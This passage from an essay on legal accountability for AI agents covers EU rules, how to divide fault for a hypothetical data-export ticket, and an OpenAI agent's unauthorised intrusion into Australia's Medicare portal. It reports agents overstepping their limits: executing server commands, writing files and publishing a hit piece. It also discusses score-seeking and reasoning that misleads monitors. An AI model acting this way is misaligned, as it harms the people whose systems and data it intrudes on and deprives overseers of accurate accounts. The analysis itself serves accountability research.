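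The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the main requirements, including logging, to December 2, 2027 for listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The articles on incidents and explanations are in a different chapter, but they apply only to high-risk systems, so they will probably have little effect before those dates. Article 55 has applied since August 2, 2025, and a voluntary code of practice fills in its details. Developers who sign the code agree to include a root-cause analysis in their incident reports, which is the closest the EU's AI rules come to covering why a model did something.

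### Whether records of authority are enough

Many lawyers and engineers would say that none of these rules needs to cover an agent's reasons, because only people and companies can be held accountable. On this view, a good record shows who set up the agent, what authority it had and who approved its actions, which is enough for the law to assign responsibility.

The best support for this position is historical. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Shruti Rajagopalan on two thousand years of nonhuman legal persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. All of them have acted through human officeholders whom the law can "locate, question, prosecute, and replace", so no court has had to establish a river's motives. Rajagopalan argues that the problem with AI agents is that they may have no identifiable human in that role, and a record of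 authority could supply one.

Wang (2026) designs such a record in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*. Each important action gets a certificate that shows what was authorized, under whose authority, and with what approval. The certificate also states whether the approval could have stopped the action or the system only detected it afterwards. This matters for blame because a manager who reviewed a report the next morning could not have prevented the export.

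The position also makes it harder for a company to escape liability by blaming its agent. After the attack on Hugging Face, an expert quoted by Scimex (2026) warned that "the AI went rogue" must not become a way to shift responsibility away from institutions. If a company's liability depended on its agent's motive, the company could hire experts to argue that the motive was unknowable.

Knowing who had authority over an agent doesn't settle how much they are at fault. *The Accountability Gap* (Jonas, 2026) discusses an agent called MJ Rathbun, which contributed to scientific software and published a hit piece on someone. Its anonymous operator called the project a social experiment and denied ordering the attack or reading the piece before publication. A record of authority would identify the operator as answerable whether or not the denial is true. But most people would judge an operator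 who ordered the attack more harshly than one who carelessly left an agent unsupervised, and the record might not show which happened.

Even Wang's design covers somewhat more than authority. One of its five steps preserves what the software running the agent "believed, expected, or depended on at decision time". In history C, such an entry might have read "table is a test copy". That would have been a useful lead, but it would still be a stated reason, which might not be what led the agent to act.

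### Dividing fault for ticket 4471

The opposing position is that a forum needs the agent's reasons to divide fault among the user, the deployer, the developer and an attacker. The four histories behind ticket 4471 test this claim:

| What led to the export | Who is probably at fault | What could change that judgment |
|---|---|---|
| An employee asked for it | The retailer for its rule, and the employee if the request was improper | The employee's purpose |
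| Hidden text in an email | The attacker, along with the retailer or developer if their protection was poor | Whether the text actually caused the export |
| The agent mistook the table for a test copy | The retailer if the table was badly labeled, or the developer if the model ignored a clear label | What the agent had read about the table |
| The agent expected a higher score | The retailer, which designed the scoring | Whether the agent ignored an instruction to limit its use of data |

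The party at fault differs across the rows, so the claim is at least partly right. But the information needed is often not the agent's motivating reason. It is a person's purpose in the case of the employee's request, and a cause in the case of the hidden text, which replaying the ticket without the text could establish.

The agent's own reasons matter most when a forum must decide whether the agent was mistaken about the table or was pursuing a score. These two cases are also the hardest to tell apart, so a forum that required the agent's reason before dividing fault would often be relying on a chain of thought or an uncertain reading of activations.

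Accountability doesn't always require knowing why the agent acted. Whichever of the four histories is true, the customers can claim against the retailer, at least for the loose rule. The agent's reason then matters mainly in a second dispute, in which the retailer tries to recover some of the money from the developer. If the evidence in that dispute is inconclusive, the party with the burden of proof loses, though the contract between them may already divide the loss.

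Insurers have an interest in both disputes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. The expense then falls mainly on claims large enough to justify it. Insurers also have reason to care about the cause after paying, because an agent that pursues scores is likely to produce more claims.

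People who demand an agent's reasons sometimes really want its instructions. In *capability is not culpability*, outsideshot argues that nobody can assign responsibility for an OpenAI incident while the company keeps the prompt private. The prompt records what people told the agent to do and what they failed to rule out. It is better evidence of human fault than anything the agent wrote about itself, so a forum should probably ask for it first.

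### The case against compulsory reasons

If reasons help to divide fault, a legislature might require every agent to log its reasons before it acts. Critics can object that the logs would fill with polished text, expose private information and make overseers too confident.

The census case illustrates the first danger, because the Commerce Department needed an acceptable reason on the record and its staff went looking for one. A developer whose agents must log reasons has a similar incentive to train them to write acceptable ones. Penalizing a model for text that reveals misbehavior can also teach it to misbehave without revealing it. Even so, the false census reason eventually helped the challengers, because they could compare it with the emails. A required reason can be useful as a claim to test, but only if somebody keeps the records needed to test it and has the time to do so.

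Logging an agent's reasoning can put privacy at risk. At the retailer, the reasoning about ticket 4471 might repeat the customer's address, complaint and payment problems, so a log meant to explain one exposure of data could lead to another. Aviation rules suggest a partial solution. US law bars the NTSB from releasing cockpit voice recordings to the public, although it can publish the relevant parts of a transcript. An operator could likewise seal the agent's reasoning and open it only for an investigation. Sealed records can still leak, so the operator should also delete them on schedule when no investigation is under way.

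The danger of false assurance is harder to remove. Anthropic's monitor excused Mythos 5 because it accepted the model's reasoning, and a compliance officer reviewing ten thousand plausible entries would probably do no better. Labeling each entry as an unverified statement by the agent would be accurate but might not change how people read it.

These objections apply most strongly to a duty to produce a justification for each action, and less to a duty to preserve the reasoning a model already writes, along with the context and tool outputs. Preserving this material still creates some pressure, because a developer that expects a court to read the reasoning would want it to look harmless. A law could reduce that pressure by leaving the content of the reasoning unregulated and prohibiting developers from rewarding models for how it looks.

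### The breach of the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, which was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved public and non-public data from Medicare's statistics portal.

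According to OpenAI's email to the agency, which Information Age quotes, the agent discovered that it could run commands on the server without an account or password by submitting them through the portal's public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records or deleted anything.

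The email confirms that the agent wrote at least the test file to the server, which settles an early dispute. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 24, he said the agent had written files to the server, but Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's published account did not mention this.

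Records of authority would have been of limited use at the portal. Novaknown explains that the reporting tool accepted requests from anonymous guests, so a log there could have correctly recorded that guests were allowed to send requests without identifying OpenAI or showing that one request exploited a flaw. OpenAI's own records did connect the agent to the company, and that was enough to make OpenAI answerable. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to" and apologized.

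Much of the fault is also clear without the agent's reason. OpenAI ran the agent without the usual safeguards. Its security team had documented the breach by August 12 but did not notify Services Australia until September 10, 29 days later. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Services Australia had a vulnerable server, and its staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours because they checked the relevant inbox once a day.

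Criminal liability is less clear. Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offense to intentionally access restricted data while knowing that the access is unauthorized. OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend". If that is true, no person at OpenAI had the required intention, and the agent cannot commit the offense because it is not a person. Ayres and Balkin's approach would avoid this problem because liability would depend on whether OpenAI took reasonable care when it gave an agent with weakened safeguards access to the internet.

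OpenAI's statement describes what the company intended but doesn't explain why the agent acted as it did. The agent may have mistaken the flaw for a normal feature of a public tool. It may have known that the data was off limits and continued in order to complete its task, or it may have learned in training that hard-to-find data earns a higher score. The test file is some evidence against an innocent mistake, since reading published statistics doesn't require creating a file on a server. But the agent could also have created the file as a clumsy step toward getting the data.

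To judge whether OpenAI's repairs will work, Australia needs to know which explanation is right, though it did not need to know this to demand an apology or faster notification. Clearer boundaries would help an agent that had made a mistake, but would do little to stop one that had recognized the boundary and crossed it.

The breach is weak evidence for requiring agents to log a reason for each action. OpenAI had kept enough records to discover the breach almost two months later, in a review of billions of runs, but it lacked an earlier check of those records and a deadline for telling the victim. A logged reason would have added almost nothing, because the agent could truthfully have entered "research medical spending" with every request, including the one that created the test file.
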